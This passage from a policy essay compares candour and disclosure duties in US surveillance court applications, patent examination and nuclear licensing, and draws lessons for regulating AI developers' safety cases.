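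Three months later her successor, James Boasberg, wrote in *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2020) that there was "little doubt" the government had breached its duty. He barred officials under disciplinary or criminal review for their work on surveillance applications from taking part in new ones. An English judge would have considered discharging the order, but the last order against Page had expired in 2017. The court could still restrict the government's use of the information it had collected, but it could not undo the intrusion on Page's privacy.

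### The Woods procedures: a document for every claim

The FBI already had a system for preventing such errors. In November 2000 the court complained of mistakes in 75 applications, and the FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods procedures. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) explains how they work.

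The case agent compiles a "Woods file" with a document supporting each factual statement in the application. To support a statement that the target flew to a certain country in March, for example, the file should contain the travel record. If a statement describes an informant's reliability, the agent must confirm it with the informant's handler or someone else in authority and put the confirmation in the file. The agent must also search FBI databases for any criminal investigation of the target and any past relationship between the target and the FBI. A supervisor then checks the file against the application, and the agent and supervisor both sign a form before the Justice Department submits the application.

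Checking each sentence in an application against a supporting document is a good way to catch a wrong date or an exaggerated quotation, but the agent needs no document for a fact that the application omits. A Woods file for the Page applications could have contained a genuine record that the FBI considered Steele's source truthful, and the supervisor could have ticked the matching sentence in the application without reading what the source had said. Similarly, a regulator could follow every link from a safety case to a genuine test report without discovering the tests that the developer left out.

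### The audit of 29 applications

Horowitz wanted to know whether the Page case was unusual. His auditors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications to surveil US persons that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of them, and in three of those cases it did not know whether a file had ever existed. The auditors found apparent errors or inadequately supported statements in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application and reaching roughly 65 in the worst.

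After the auditors reported this in March 2020, the court ordered the government to assess the damage, and FBI lawyers reviewed all 29 applications. The Justice Department then notified the court of 209 errors in 27 of them and judged four to be material, meaning they could have influenced the court's decision on probable cause. In the first, the FBI told the judge that a target had expressed support for an organisation, but didn't mention evidence that he did so to provoke the police. In the second, it described a target as supporting a particular group when the evidence showed support for a cause. In the third, it dated a target's use of a bank account with more confidence than the records allowed. In the fourth, it left out a required statement about an informant's reliability.

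The department sorted the other 205 as follows.

| Type of error judged not material | Number |
|---|---|
| Statement departed from its source document | 93 |
| Wrong date | 42 |
| Typing error | 38 |
| No supporting document found anywhere | 17 |
| Information attributed to the wrong source | 15 |

The auditors also found 209 statements for which the Woods file lacked adequate support, although the FBI later found that support elsewhere. (The two totals are the same by coincidence.) When the FBI checked its files for more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 were missing or incomplete, including the four from the sample.

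The department concluded that none of the errors had undermined a finding of probable cause, but the government had decided for itself which of its errors were material, and the auditors took no position. A writer for Lawfare, a website on national security law, took the department's conclusion to mean that the audit had found mostly technical mistakes that had not affected any decision. That is a fair description of the typing errors, but some of the government's other judgements look generous. It classed as immaterial a statement that a target had returned from the country whose spies were the concern, when according to the file he had returned from a different continent.

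The auditors compared what the FBI had written with what was in the file, but did not look for relevant facts that the FBI had omitted. The worst failures in the Page case were omissions of this kind. The accuracy check found four material errors in 29 applications, but the number of material omissions could be higher. The figures also cannot be projected onto the 3,399 applications of the period, because the auditors picked their sample by judgement, not at random.

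The results still reflect poorly on self-checking. Agents and supervisors were supposed to have signed a form confirming that the documents supported every statement. Yet 162 of the 209 errors were identified from concerns that outside auditors had raised. FBI lawyers found the other 47 only in the review that followed the court's order, so they could evidently find mistakes once somebody outside the bureau insisted that they look.

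Some of the later reforms addressed this. Justice Department lawyers stopped warning the FBI which applications they would inspect, and in May 2020 they began completeness reviews, which search a sample of applications for material facts that the FBI left out. Since July 2021, the field agent who knows the case has normally sworn to the facts, instead of a headquarters official who relied on the field office. The completeness reviews seem the most useful change, though they are slow and cover only some applications.

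### Rule 13: correcting the record afterwards

Under Rule 13(a) of the court's rules of procedure, if the government discovers that it has misstated or omitted a material fact, it must immediately write to the judge who received the application. The letter must identify the error, correct it, and explain how it happened. The government must also propose what to do with any information it collected as a result and any changes to how it uses the order.

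This obliges the government to consider consequences as well as facts, which a bare duty to correct would not. But the obligation begins only when the government discovers the error and accepts that it is material. In July 2018, ten months after the surveillance of Page ended, the department wrote to the court about some omissions and maintained that the applications would still have justified the orders. Horowitz had not yet reported, and the court had no one else to ask. According to a summary in Georgetown Law's *Document Links*, an archive of papers on surveillance law, the inspector general's office discovered the FBI's failure to disclose Page's relationship with the other agency and the altered email. The department gave the court more of the facts in 2019, after investigators with access to the FBI's records had found them.

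### Lawyers appointed to help the court

Since 2015 the court has kept a list of outside lawyers and experts whom it can appoint as amicus curiae, or "friend of the court". A judge should normally appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, and may appoint one in other cases. The amicus usually argues for privacy and civil liberties, but does not represent the target and cannot ask the target what happened.

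No amicus took part in the Page applications. One might have pressed the FBI about its reliance on Steele, but an amicus who read only the application would have known no more than the judge about Page's work for the other agency. Orlov, by contrast, could expose Tugushev's omissions because he had been present at the events in dispute.

In January 2020 the court appointed David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, as an amicus to assess the government's promised reforms. He advised that they did not go far enough. Some Republicans objected to his appointment because he had publicly defended the Page applications. An appointed critic needs enough expertise to understand the file, and people tend to acquire it by working for the party they are later asked to criticise.

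Congress changed these arrangements in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024). An amicus can now address only the specific issues the court identifies, so one who notices another weakness may have no standing to raise it. The court's presiding judge must also designate at least one attorney to review applications that target US persons. This attorney must give the judge a written analysis of whether the evidence is sufficient and of any material weakness in the application. The attorney also recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the application, or to demand more information.

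The reviewing attorney may be more useful than an amicus in a case like Page's, because the attorney reviews the evidence as well as the law. But Congress did not expressly give the attorney access to the FBI's case file. A careful reader of the application might ask whether Steele's source had confirmed his reports, and that question alone could have changed the outcome. But nothing in the application would have prompted a question about the other agency. Anyone creating a similar role for AI safety cases would have to decide how much of the developer's underlying material the appointed challenger could see.

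### What the law requires in 2026

The 2024 Act also changed what the government must tell the court. Officials must swear to the facts in an application and include any information they know of that might help the target, unless it only repeats something already there. They must certify that they have told the Attorney General or a government lawyer about everything that might reasonably cast doubt on the application. If information comes from a political organisation, they must name the organisation and explain how they corroborated the information, a requirement that is plainly a response to Steele.

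Congress also required that, where practicable, the judge who issued an order against a US person hear any application to extend it. The government must summarise the intelligence the surveillance has produced so far, or explain why it has produced none. A judge who remembers the first application can more easily notice that a promised confirmation never arrived, but may also be reluctant to conclude that the original order was a mistake. English courts take the opposite risk when they make a claimant start again at the return date.

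The penalties apply to individuals. An official who knowingly makes a false declaration to the court can go to prison for up to ten years, and one who commits intentional misconduct before the court faces at least suspension without pay or removal. These penalties would cover an official who altered an email, as Clinesmith did, but probably not an agent who believed it or a team that never compared its notes with its application. The new disclosure duties have a similar gap because they cover only what the applicant or the person swearing to the facts knows. Congress partly filled this gap by ordering the Attorney General to issue procedures for reviewing case files, so that applications against US persons are accurate and complete.

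Under Section 702 of FISA, the court also approves a whole programme of surveillance for up to a year at a time. The government may then collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. The programme also collects messages from Americans who write to them, and FBI staff can search these under rules that the court approves. The authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, the day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension. The lapse did not stop the programme, because a court order from March allows collection until March 2027. It also did not affect orders of the kind used against Page.

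That order came with a ruling the government has kept secret. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. Officials had until 13 September to declassify the ruling or publish a summary, and by 27 October had done neither. Eight days after the ruling, the government published a fact sheet that put the FBI's compliance in its searches of Americans' data at 98.9 per cent. None of the seven fact sheets it issued that month mentioned the court's findings.

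Congress was therefore deciding whether to renew the programme while the public had the government's favourable figures but not the court's criticism. The inspector general had reported a similar compliance rate, 98.6 per cent for the year to April 2025, but also found the FBI's internal auditing office understaffed and would not conclude that its problems were over. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that in late November senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were still pressing for renewal before the newly elected Congress took office.

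## Patent examination: candour owed to an agency, and the cost of too much disclosure

A patent examiner, like a judge of the surveillance court, normally hears from only one party. A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention for a number of years. In the United States, an inventor applies for one to the Patent and Trademark Office. An examiner there compares the invention with the prior art, which includes earlier patents, publications and products, to decide whether it is new and would not have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. Competitors whom the patent would harm take no part, and the Office keeps most applications secret for roughly the first eighteen months.

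Patent examination resembles the review of a safety case more closely than a court hearing does. The examiner is a technical official who works through a long document, often over several years and several rounds of questions. Examiners can search for earlier patents, but they cannot repeat the applicant's experiments or discover the applicant's private sales. In 1949 the Supreme Court endorsed the view that the Patent Office must rely on the integrity of the people who appear before it, and that they owe it "the highest degree of candor and good faith".

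### What Rule 56 requires

eCFR's *Duty to disclose information material to patentability*, the federal regulation that patent lawyers call Rule 56, places the duty on individuals: each named inventor, each attorney or agent who works on the application, and anyone else who is substantively involved in it and associated with the inventor or the owner. A scientist who helps to draft the application must therefore disclose a damaging document that she knows about. A colleague who has nothing to do with the application need not disclose such a document, even if he is the only person in the company who has read it.

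Information is material if it adds to what the examiner already has and either establishes a prima facie case against one of the patent's claims (the numbered statements that define what the patent covers) or contradicts a position the applicant takes in arguing for the patent. A prima facie case is one that would require the examiner to reject the claim if the applicant offered no answer. If an applicant argues that nobody in the field thought a certain design would work, a letter in which its own engineer recommends that design is material, even if the applicant has a good explanation for the letter.

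This is narrower than the English test, which covers whatever the judge needs to know. But the rule on contradictory information would suit a safety case well. A developer that argued its model could not plan a cyberattack would have to disclose any result suggesting that it could.

Rule 56 covers only what the individual knows to be material, so nobody has to search for prior art. USPTO's *Sources of Information under 37 CFR 1.56* quotes an appeal court's warning that a person who has notice of apparently material information cannot escape the duty to disclose by ignoring it. This warning discourages deliberate ignorance, but it is much weaker than a duty to inquire properly.

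The duty under Rule 56 lasts only while a claim is pending. An owner who finds a damaging document after the Office grants the patent has no obligation to send it in, although the duty applies again if the patent returns to the Office for reexamination. The surveillance court's Rule 13 requires the government to correct an application even after the judge has granted the order. A safety case needs something closer to Rule 13, because much of the evidence about a model appears only after people start to use it.

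Rule 56 also does not require fair presentation, which to an English judge means more than merely exhibiting the documents. An applicant satisfies the rule by submitting the material information in the prescribed form, and need not say which document most threatens the application.

### What Abbott told two patent offices

The leading case on breach of this duty concerned a disposable strip that people with diabetes use to test their blood. Some earlier sensors had a protective membrane to keep red blood cells from sticking to the electrode. The application for the strip dated from 1984, and examiners rejected it for thirteen years, repeatedly because of an earlier patent owned by Abbott Laboratories. That patent described a protective membrane used "optionally, but preferably when being used on live blood".

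In 1997 Abbott, which by then owned the application too, made a new argument. Its attorney, Lawrence Pope, and its research director, Gordon Sanghera, said the strip was new because it could test whole blood (drawn blood with all its cells) without a membrane. This conflicted with the sentence in the earlier patent, which seemed to say that the membrane had always been optional. The examiner agreed to consider evidence that specialists at the time would have thought the membrane essential. Sanghera then swore that a skilled reader would not have understood the sentence to make the membrane optional for whole blood, and Pope dismissed the wording as "mere patent phraseology". The examiner allowed the patent.

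Abbott had already told the European Patent Office the opposite. In 1994 and 1995 its European lawyers were defending the European version of the earlier patent against a German invention that needed a different kind of membrane. They quoted the same sentence, called it "unequivocally clear", and said the protective membrane was optional. Pope and Sanghera knew about these submissions and chose not to give them to the American examiner.

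In a separate opinion in the appeal of *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Co.*, Judge O'Malley quoted the trial judge on why Abbott's candour mattered so much. While the question was what the old patent said, the examiner could read it and discount the lawyer's interpretation. When the question became how specialists would have understood it, the examiner depended completely on Abbott for the evidence on both sides. Safety cases also contain both kinds of statement. A regulator can read a test transcript and form its own view, but if the developer writes that experts consider the test adequate, the regulator needs the developer to disclose any experts who do not.

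### Why the court narrowed the doctrine

Abbott sued several competitors over their test strips, and they defended themselves by alleging inequitable conduct, meaning that the owner had deceived the Office while seeking the patent. In 2008 the trial judge, William Alsup, found inequitable conduct and held the whole patent unenforceable. He also held its main claims invalid for obviousness, a ruling that survived every appeal. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, then reconsidered inequitable conduct en banc, with eleven judges sitting together.

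Writing for a majority of six in *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company*, Rader (2011) called the penalty for deceiving the Patent Office the "atomic bomb" of patent law. Deception over a single claim makes every claim in the patent unenforceable, and it can make related patents unenforceable too. The owner may have to pay the other side's legal fees, and the attorney's reputation may never recover. Rader thought that this harsh penalty, combined with loose tests for imposing it, had done harm both in court and at the Office.

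Accused infringers routinely alleged inequitable conduct in court, and Rader cited an estimate that defendants did so in 80 per cent of infringement cases. The allegation let them demand papers about what the company had done before filing for the patent, and it kept the attorney who had obtained the patent off the owner's litigation team. It also made cases slower, costlier and harder to settle.

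Applicants protected themselves by sending Patent Office examiners everything. The government's brief described an applicant who submitted 900 references without indicating which were most relevant. A biotechnology trade association described another submission with an eighteen-page list of references. Such submissions left examiners less time for the few documents that mattered, and the backlog of applications grew.

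The court therefore tightened both parts of the defence. Withheld information is now material only if the Office would have refused a claim had it known about it (but-for materiality). The court made an exception for "affirmative egregious misconduct", such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit, which is material whether or not it affected the outcome. The accused infringer must also prove, by clear and convincing evidence, a specific intent to deceive. For a withheld document, that means showing that the person knew of it, knew it was material, and deliberately decided to withhold it. If the evidence supports an innocent explanation equally well, the defence fails.

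Negligence, or even gross negligence, in meeting the duty of candour is no longer enough for an applicant to lose a patent. Tugushev lost his freezing order because he recklessly failed to check whether his denial was true, but an equally careless patent applicant would probably keep the patent.

### The case for a broader standard

Bryson, writing for four judges, accepted the strict test of intent but argued that but-for materiality would leave applicants with little reason to be honest. An applicant that hides somebody's earlier use of the invention risks almost nothing if the court will punish the concealment only when that use would have defeated the patent anyway. Carr reasoned the same way about freezing orders.

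Bryson somewhat overstates this, because an applicant who conceals a fact that would have defeated only one claim out of twenty still risks losing the other nineteen. But his argument holds for a fact that would have defeated the whole patent, and for one that would have made the examiner ask harder questions without quite justifying a refusal. Under the new test, an applicant can conceal the second kind of fact without endangering the patent.

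He also thought the Office knew best what its examiners needed. The Office considered a but-for test when it revised Rule 56 in 1992, but rejected it because examiners would not receive enough information. In American securities law, which faces a similar choice, the Supreme Court asks whether a reasonable shareholder would have considered the omitted fact important, without requiring proof that it would have changed the shareholder's vote. The Court also worried that managers would bury shareholders in trivial information, but it did not think a but-for test was necessary to prevent that.

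Rader answered that an owner who would have received the patent anyway gained nothing from the misconduct, and that enforcing a valid patent does not harm the public. This reasoning works only if a court can tell what the examiner would have done without the misconduct. Courts cannot make examiners testify about their reasoning, so the judge has to reconstruct it from the file years later. Reconstructing an AI regulator's decision would be harder still, because the regulator might have responded to an awkward result by asking for another month of tests or attaching a condition to its approval.

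O'Malley proposed letting trial judges match the penalty to the seriousness of the deception, by refusing to enforce only some of the patent's claims or by just dismissing the lawsuit. This seems the best answer to the majority's concerns, since both harms Rader described came from the size of the penalty. With a range of penalties, courts could keep a broad duty of disclosure without making a whole patent unenforceable over a minor omission.

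When the case went back to the trial court, Alsup (2012), in *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company*, found inequitable conduct again, even under the narrower test. The examiner had already identified the troublesome sentence, and the European submissions would have shown that Abbott itself had taken it literally. Sanghera was a close friend of one of the earlier patent's inventors but had never asked him what the sentence meant. Pope and Sanghera said they had thought the European submissions dealt with another type of membrane. Alsup did not believe them, and noted that no document from the time supported their account.

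Alsup also explained that, under the new test, an applicant may knowingly withhold a document that contradicts its own argument, even in the hope that this will help it win, so long as it does not know that the document would lead to a rejection. The defence has still succeeded in some cases since then. The law firm Klarquist's list of later rulings includes several from 2012 to 2014 in which the Federal Circuit upheld findings of inequitable conduct. It also includes one from 2012 in which the court overturned such a finding even though the trial judge had not believed the applicant's witness.

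### How strong is the evidence on over-disclosure?

Judges on both sides of the case agreed with the Office that applicants were swamping examiners with marginal documents. The evidence for how much damage this did is weaker. Rader relied on examples from briefs and on a 2009 statement by a section of the American Bar Association, neither of which measures how many bad patents got through. His 80 per cent figure for allegations in court was already 23 years old when he used it, having come from a 1988 paper by a lawyers' committee.

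It is also unclear whether the court had to narrow materiality to reduce over-disclosure. Rader pointed out that a stricter test of intent, which the same court had adopted in 1988, had not stopped the problem. Bryson replied that later decisions had not applied that test consistently. The Office told the court that requiring strict proof of intent would largely solve the problem and that it did not want materiality narrowed. Because over-disclosure burdened the Office most, its opinion deserved more weight than the majority gave it.

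The ruling may not have changed applicants' habits much either. Irving, a patent attorney, predicted in an article soon afterwards that allegations of inequitable conduct would probably not decline. The Office proposed revising Rule 56 in 2016, but the eCFR text shows no amendment since 2012. Applicants therefore must still disclose information that contradicts their arguments, although withholding it will often not put the patent at risk. A cautious attorney who wants to obey the rule still has good reason to send in too much, because omitting a document can breach Rule 56 but submitting it among 899 others does not.

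### Supplemental examination: a protected way to correct the record

In September 2011, four months after the appeal ruling, Congress took a different approach to the harsh penalty by creating supplemental examination, which lets a patent owner correct the record before anyone uses the mistake in court. The procedure has been available since September 2012 and covers patents of any age. It is set out in section 257 of the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*.

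Suppose a company finds an old invoice showing that it sold its product long before it applied for the patent, which could make the patent invalid. As the patent owner, only the company may request supplemental examination. It files the request, pays a fee and submits the invoice. An owner can submit almost any relevant information, and USPTO's *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure* (2023) mentions invoices and transcripts of recordings as well as patents and journal articles.

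The Office then has three months to decide whether the invoice raises a substantial new question of patentability. According to USPTO's *Supplemental Examination*, the invoice does so if a reasonable examiner would consider it important in deciding whether the claims deserve a patent. If it raises no such question, the Office issues a certificate saying so and the patent stands. If it does, the Office reexamines the patent and can cancel any claim it finds invalid.

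In return, no court may later hold the patent unenforceable because of conduct relating to the invoice. The company may lose claims it should never have received, but it keeps the rest. It has a right to correct its own record but no duty to, because whether it requests an examination has no bearing on whether a court will enforce the patent.

The protection depends on correcting the record early. It does not apply if an opponent has already made the allegation in detail in a lawsuit, or in the formal notice that a generic drug maker sends when it challenges a patent. The owner must also wait until the examination and any reexamination are over before suing for infringement, or the defendant can still rely on the invoice. The law firm Sterne Kessler therefore advises owners to act fast once a question arises.

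If the Office learns during the process that someone may have committed a material fraud on it, it must refer the matter to the Attorney General. The referral stays confidential unless prosecutors bring charges. Sterne Kessler describes the procedure as a way to fix unintentional failures, but the statute neither limits the protection to honest mistakes nor provides that a referral removes it. An owner who hid the invoice on purpose could apparently save the rest of the patent by confessing, at the risk of prosecution.

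That drawback may be acceptable if the offer prompts many corrections that would otherwise never be made. The Office's page on the procedure doesn't say how many requests it has received, so it is hard to judge whether it does. Anyone designing a safe harbour for AI developers who correct a safety case early would also have to consider why patent owners come forward. An owner who plans to sue knows that the defendant will search the owner's files for signs of deception, but a developer with a confidential safety case may expect no such search.

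Outsiders can correct the patent record too. BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 2001.04*, an annotated copy of part of the Office's manual, explains that third parties may send the Office information about a patent after it has issued. They can do this because the Office publishes the patent, so a competitor can read what the owner claims to have invented and look for evidence against it.

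## Nuclear licensing: when silence counts as a false statement

A company that applies for an American nuclear licence can be penalised for a false statement it honestly believed, or for failing to mention something. The owner of an American patent, by contrast, risks losing it for inequitable conduct only if somebody meant to deceive the Patent Office. The nuclear rule comes from a dispute over a geological fault at North Anna, in rural Virginia, where the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) planned to build four reactors.

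An applicant for a nuclear licence submits a safety analysis report, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. In the early 1970s the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reviewed these reports, and a separate licensing board held public hearings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced the AEC in 1975 and took over the North Anna dispute.

### What VEPCO knew about the fault

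A fault is a fracture along which rock has moved, and further movement could damage a reactor built over it. In 1970 John Funkhouser, a geology professor at a nearby college, warned VEPCO's resident engineer that he saw evidence of serious faulting at the site. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), the engineer did not understand what this meant and never told his superiors.

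Much of the rest of this account comes from a Justice Department memorandum of May 1977, which POGO, an American watchdog group, summarised in a 2011 letter to the NRC. In 1971 VEPCO's construction contractor found an extension of the fault where the company planned to build its second pair of reactors. That same year the Commission permitted construction of the first pair, relying on a report that did not mention the fault.

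According to BREDL, an environmental campaign group, the engineering firm Stone & Webster warned its client VEPCO directly on 25 April 1973. VEPCO had begun its own study of the fault around that time. Its final safety analysis report for the first two reactors, filed on 30 April, stated that "faulting of rock at this site is neither known nor is it suspected".

In May two specialists warned VEPCO that it might have to redesign the plant or move it. The company's president advised his staff to tell the Commission by telephone so that the news would not leak. In June the Commission's project director visited the site with two government geologists, who confirmed the fault. The official in charge of reactor regulation soon learned of it but left others to decide how and when to tell the licensing board. As late as 20 July the Commission's staff did not intend to ask the board to reopen its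 hearings.

Local newspapers reported the fault in early August. A citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, then asked the Commission to reopen the case. VEPCO submitted a study concluding that the fault was more than a million years old and posed no danger. In 1974 the Commission agreed that the fault was inactive and let construction continue.

For about two months, the regulator's staff knew about the fault but the board responsible for the hearings did not. An AI developer could mention a bad test result in a call with one official and later truthfully claim that it had told the regulator. So a disclosure rule needs to specify who must be told, preferably in writing. The press and the Coalition eventually forced the North Anna matter into the open, but they could do so because the licensing hearings were public.

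### Liability for an honest omission

The Coalition at first alleged 24 false statements, and the parties agreed to examine 19. In September 1975 the licensing board found 12 and fined VEPCO $60,000, the maximum of $5,000 for each. In 1976 the Commission reduced this to seven statements and $32,500. Both VEPCO and the Coalition appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Virginia, which upheld the Commission's order in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

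The Atomic Energy Act lets the Commission penalise "any material false statement" in an application. VEPCO had made some false statements in writing. It had also not presented evidence of suspected faulting at the licensing hearings or handed over its geology consultant's reports. The Commission ruled, and the court agreed, that silence on a matter of major importance to a licence could be a false statement, because the Commission needed full information to do its job.

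The court also agreed that a company can be liable without knowing that its statement is false. The parties had stipulated that VEPCO believed what it said, but the judges held that honest belief was not a defence. The licensing board had given the best reason for this. It accepted that a fine cannot deter an innocent mistake, but said a fine can deter ignorance by encouraging companies to work harder at gathering accurate information. The board's rule therefore partly serves the same purpose as the English duty of proper inquiry.

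Under the Commission's test, information is material if a reasonable member of its staff should consider it in doing the job. The test doesn't require proof that an official relied on the false statement or would have acted differently. Once the Commission knew the facts, it let VEPCO build over the fault, so VEPCO could have argued that its silence was immaterial under the but-for test that now applies to patents. Under its own test, the Commission was entitled to judge for itself whether the fault was harmless.

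The Commission cleared VEPCO on two charges concerning a consultant's opinion, because he sincerely held it and had investigated properly. The Coalition feared that companies could now use their experts' opinions to escape liability. The judges replied that the decision would not protect an insincere opinion or a false statement of fact disguised as an opinion. A developer could thus report an evaluator's view that a model is safe without guaranteeing that the view is right, as long as the evaluator believes it and has done competent work.

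The stipulation makes the legal ruling clear, but North Anna is a doubtful example of an honest company overlooking a warning. If BREDL's date is right, VEPCO filed its denial of any known or suspected fault five days after its engineering firm's warning. POGO's summary of the Justice Department memorandum describes a deliberate cover-up, but the appeal court refused to consider the memorandum because the Commission had not had it. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, expecting VEPCO to call almost the entire regulatory office to testify that the office had known about the fault and chosen not to halt construction.

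The penalty was small beside the $600 million that VEPCO had already invested in the site. VEPCO had planned to charge the fine to its customers until the licensing board forbade this. The board declined to suspend the construction permits, partly because the fault had proved inactive. The Environmental Law Reporter objected that this missed the purpose of the reporting duty, which was to let the Commission assess the danger early, whatever it eventually concluded. The objection is right, because a company must decide whether to disclose a fault before it knows how the investigation will turn out, and it should not be treated more leniently because the fault proves inactive.

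### Objections to such a broad duty

VEPCO argued that it could not report what its management did not know, but the licensing board treated information given to the resident engineer as information given to the company. The board reasoned that the Act would not protect the public if a company could escape liability because an employee, agent or contractor had failed to pass on a warning.

Lester Kornblith, who dissented in part, questioned whether VEPCO had been given fair warning. He pointed out that the Commission had changed its reporting requirements many times between 1968 and 1973. He would have excused VEPCO for several of the statements but fined it $75,000 for just one of the others. The majority thought the requirements had been clear throughout, although it accepted that the guidance may have become more specific after November 1971. In 1976 the Commission acknowledged that it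 should give applicants clear rules, but said that no set of rules could anticipate everything, since material information may "come from unexpected sources or take an unexpected form".

The industry raised the problem again when the Commission turned the ruling into a regulation. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), a memorandum from the Commission's secretary with a marked-up draft of the final rule attached, records the comments and the replies. Several commenters said that "significant" information was undefined, so cautious companies would flood the Commission with reports. They had some reason to worry about preliminary findings, because after North Anna the Commission had taken enforcement action over a failure to mention receiving draft reports.

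The Commission answered that the new rule would require a company to report information it had itself recognised as significant, not to predict what an official might consider material. This removes most of the pressure to send in every draft, but makes the duty depend on the company's own judgement. The Commission thought it could detect evasion by looking for objective signs that a company had recognised a problem. An internal email describing a result as alarming would presumably be one.

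Another commenter predicted a "compliance nightmare" if every internal file had to be complete. The Commission replied that the standard applied to records it already required companies to keep, and that the rule required no new ones. A reviewer's request for clarification also would not by itself mean that the original submission had been incomplete.

### Section 50.9

The resulting regulation, the NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), has two parts. Paragraph (a) requires all information that an applicant or licensee gives the Commission, and all records it is legally required to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". It does not mention knowledge or intent.

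Under paragraph (b), a company must notify the Commission of information that it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security. It must notify the head of the relevant regional office within two working days of identifying the information. The paragraph covers only information that no other rule requires the company to report. A company breaches it only if it has recognised the significance of the information and still fails to report it.

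Unlike the patent rule, which binds named individuals, the regulation binds the company. The Commission proposed a separate notification duty for the licensed operators who run reactors, but dropped it from the final version.

Section 50.9 covers only licensees and licence applicants, so it left out companies seeking other kinds of NRC approval. James Lieberman, a former NRC official, petitioned the agency in 2013 to extend the duty to everyone seeking its approval. The NRC found that his points had merit (*Requirement To Submit Complete and Accurate Information*, 2015). Four years later it dropped the idea, explaining that it had found no immediate safety concern (Schneidmiller, 2019, *NRC Terminates Rulemaking on Regulatory Application Accuracy*). Newer reactor rules cover some of these companies. In the June 2026 text of *§ 53.070 Completeness and accuracy of information* (eCFR), both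 duties apply to holders of certain design approvals, and applicants for those approvals must also submit complete and accurate information. AI regulation will raise the same question about companies that supply evidence for someone else's safety case.

A presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to overhaul its regulations. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that officials expected to meet the 23 November deadline.

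### Credit for prompt correction

A strict duty could discourage companies from admitting mistakes, since each correction is evidence of a breach. The Commission addressed this problem in the enforcement policy it revised alongside the regulation. If a company promptly finds and corrects an error before the Commission has relied on the information or asked about it, the Commission will generally take no enforcement action. In other cases, it considers how easy the error was to detect, how quickly the company corrected it, who found it, and whether the Commission had already relied on the information.

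As with supplemental examination of patents, the protection depends on coming forward early, but a nuclear licensee also has a continuing duty to be accurate, which a patent owner does not. The Commission's leniency is also discretionary, so a company that discovers its mistake after the licence is granted may still be penalised. If the same approach were applied to AI, the reward for correcting an error would be weakest after release, when corrections are most likely. A regulator could solve this by measuring promptness from the day the developer found the error.

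The Commission also made it easier for companies to notice errors in what their staff had said. It normally takes no action over an honest mistake in conversation unless a company official has misstated something significant. But if it sends the company a transcript or meeting summary containing the mistake, the company may face a penalty for failing to correct it promptly. An AI regulator could easily do the same by sending the developer a note of each technical meeting.

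When the Commission does act, it grades the violation by severity. The 1987 policy put a false statement in one of the two most serious categories if a company official had shown careless disregard, or if the error had probably prevented the Commission from taking regulatory action, even if nobody was careless. An error that would only have prompted another inspection or a formal request for information normally belonged in the third category, and lesser errors of more than minor significance in the fourth. The Commission reserved the label "material false statement" for egregious cases with an element of intent, because most people understood it as an accusation of lying. Some commenters wanted to keep the stigma as an incentive to report, but the Commission thought fear of the label could discourage companies from reporting. The NRC (2026) revised its enforcement policy again in February,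 so the current terms may differ.

### The result that never reached the licensing team

Suppose a junior engineer at an AI developer reruns a cyberattack test with a longer time limit, and the model succeeds. She assumes the test script is broken, saves the result in a shared folder and doesn't follow up. The licensing team, which writes the safety case, never opens the folder and tells the regulator that the model has failed every version of the test.

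If the law punished only knowing falsehoods, nobody would have broken it, because the engineer told the regulator nothing and the licensing team believed what it wrote. The good-faith defences in some American AI statutes could lead to the same outcome. Punishing only knowing falsehoods also gives the company a reason to keep its licensing team away from the engineers, since the team can't be punished for false statements it believes.

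The company would be liable under paragraph (a) of section 50.9 because its statement was false and a competent reviewer would have wanted the missing result. The size of the penalty would depend on how the company missed the folder and how much the result mattered. If the licensing team found the result a week later and reported it before the regulator had relied on the safety case or asked about the test, the company would probably face no penalty. That seems a fair way to treat a developer that has thousands of test results and makes a few honest mistakes.

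Paragraph (b) works less well. Suppose the engineer runs the test after the regulator has approved the model, so the safety case was accurate when the company submitted it. The company then has to report the result only if it has identified it as significant, and the one person who saw it thought it was a glitch. VEPCO's resident engineer made the same kind of misjudgement in 1970. The licensing board held VEPCO responsible for what he had heard, but under the wording of paragraph (b), the developer would probably not be held responsible for failing to report the result.

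The NRC partly closes this gap with a separate rule on reporting defects. Under the 1987 enforcement policy, it could penalize a company for an inadequate review if a proper one would have led to a report. A similar rule for AI would need to require developers to send unexpected results to someone qualified to judge them, because otherwise the two-day deadline might never start.

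## The EU AI Act: information duties and the right to be heard

Developers do not need a licence to release an AI model in the European Union, unlike American power companies, which need one to run a nuclear reactor. The EU AI Act instead requires developers to assess and reduce their models' risks, and lets the European Commission investigate. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can therefore read a developer's account of a model without having to accept or reject it.

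The strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause very large-scale harm. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff from the evaluation group METR, explains that these duties bind any company that has used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. Under Article 55 of the Act, the company must evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

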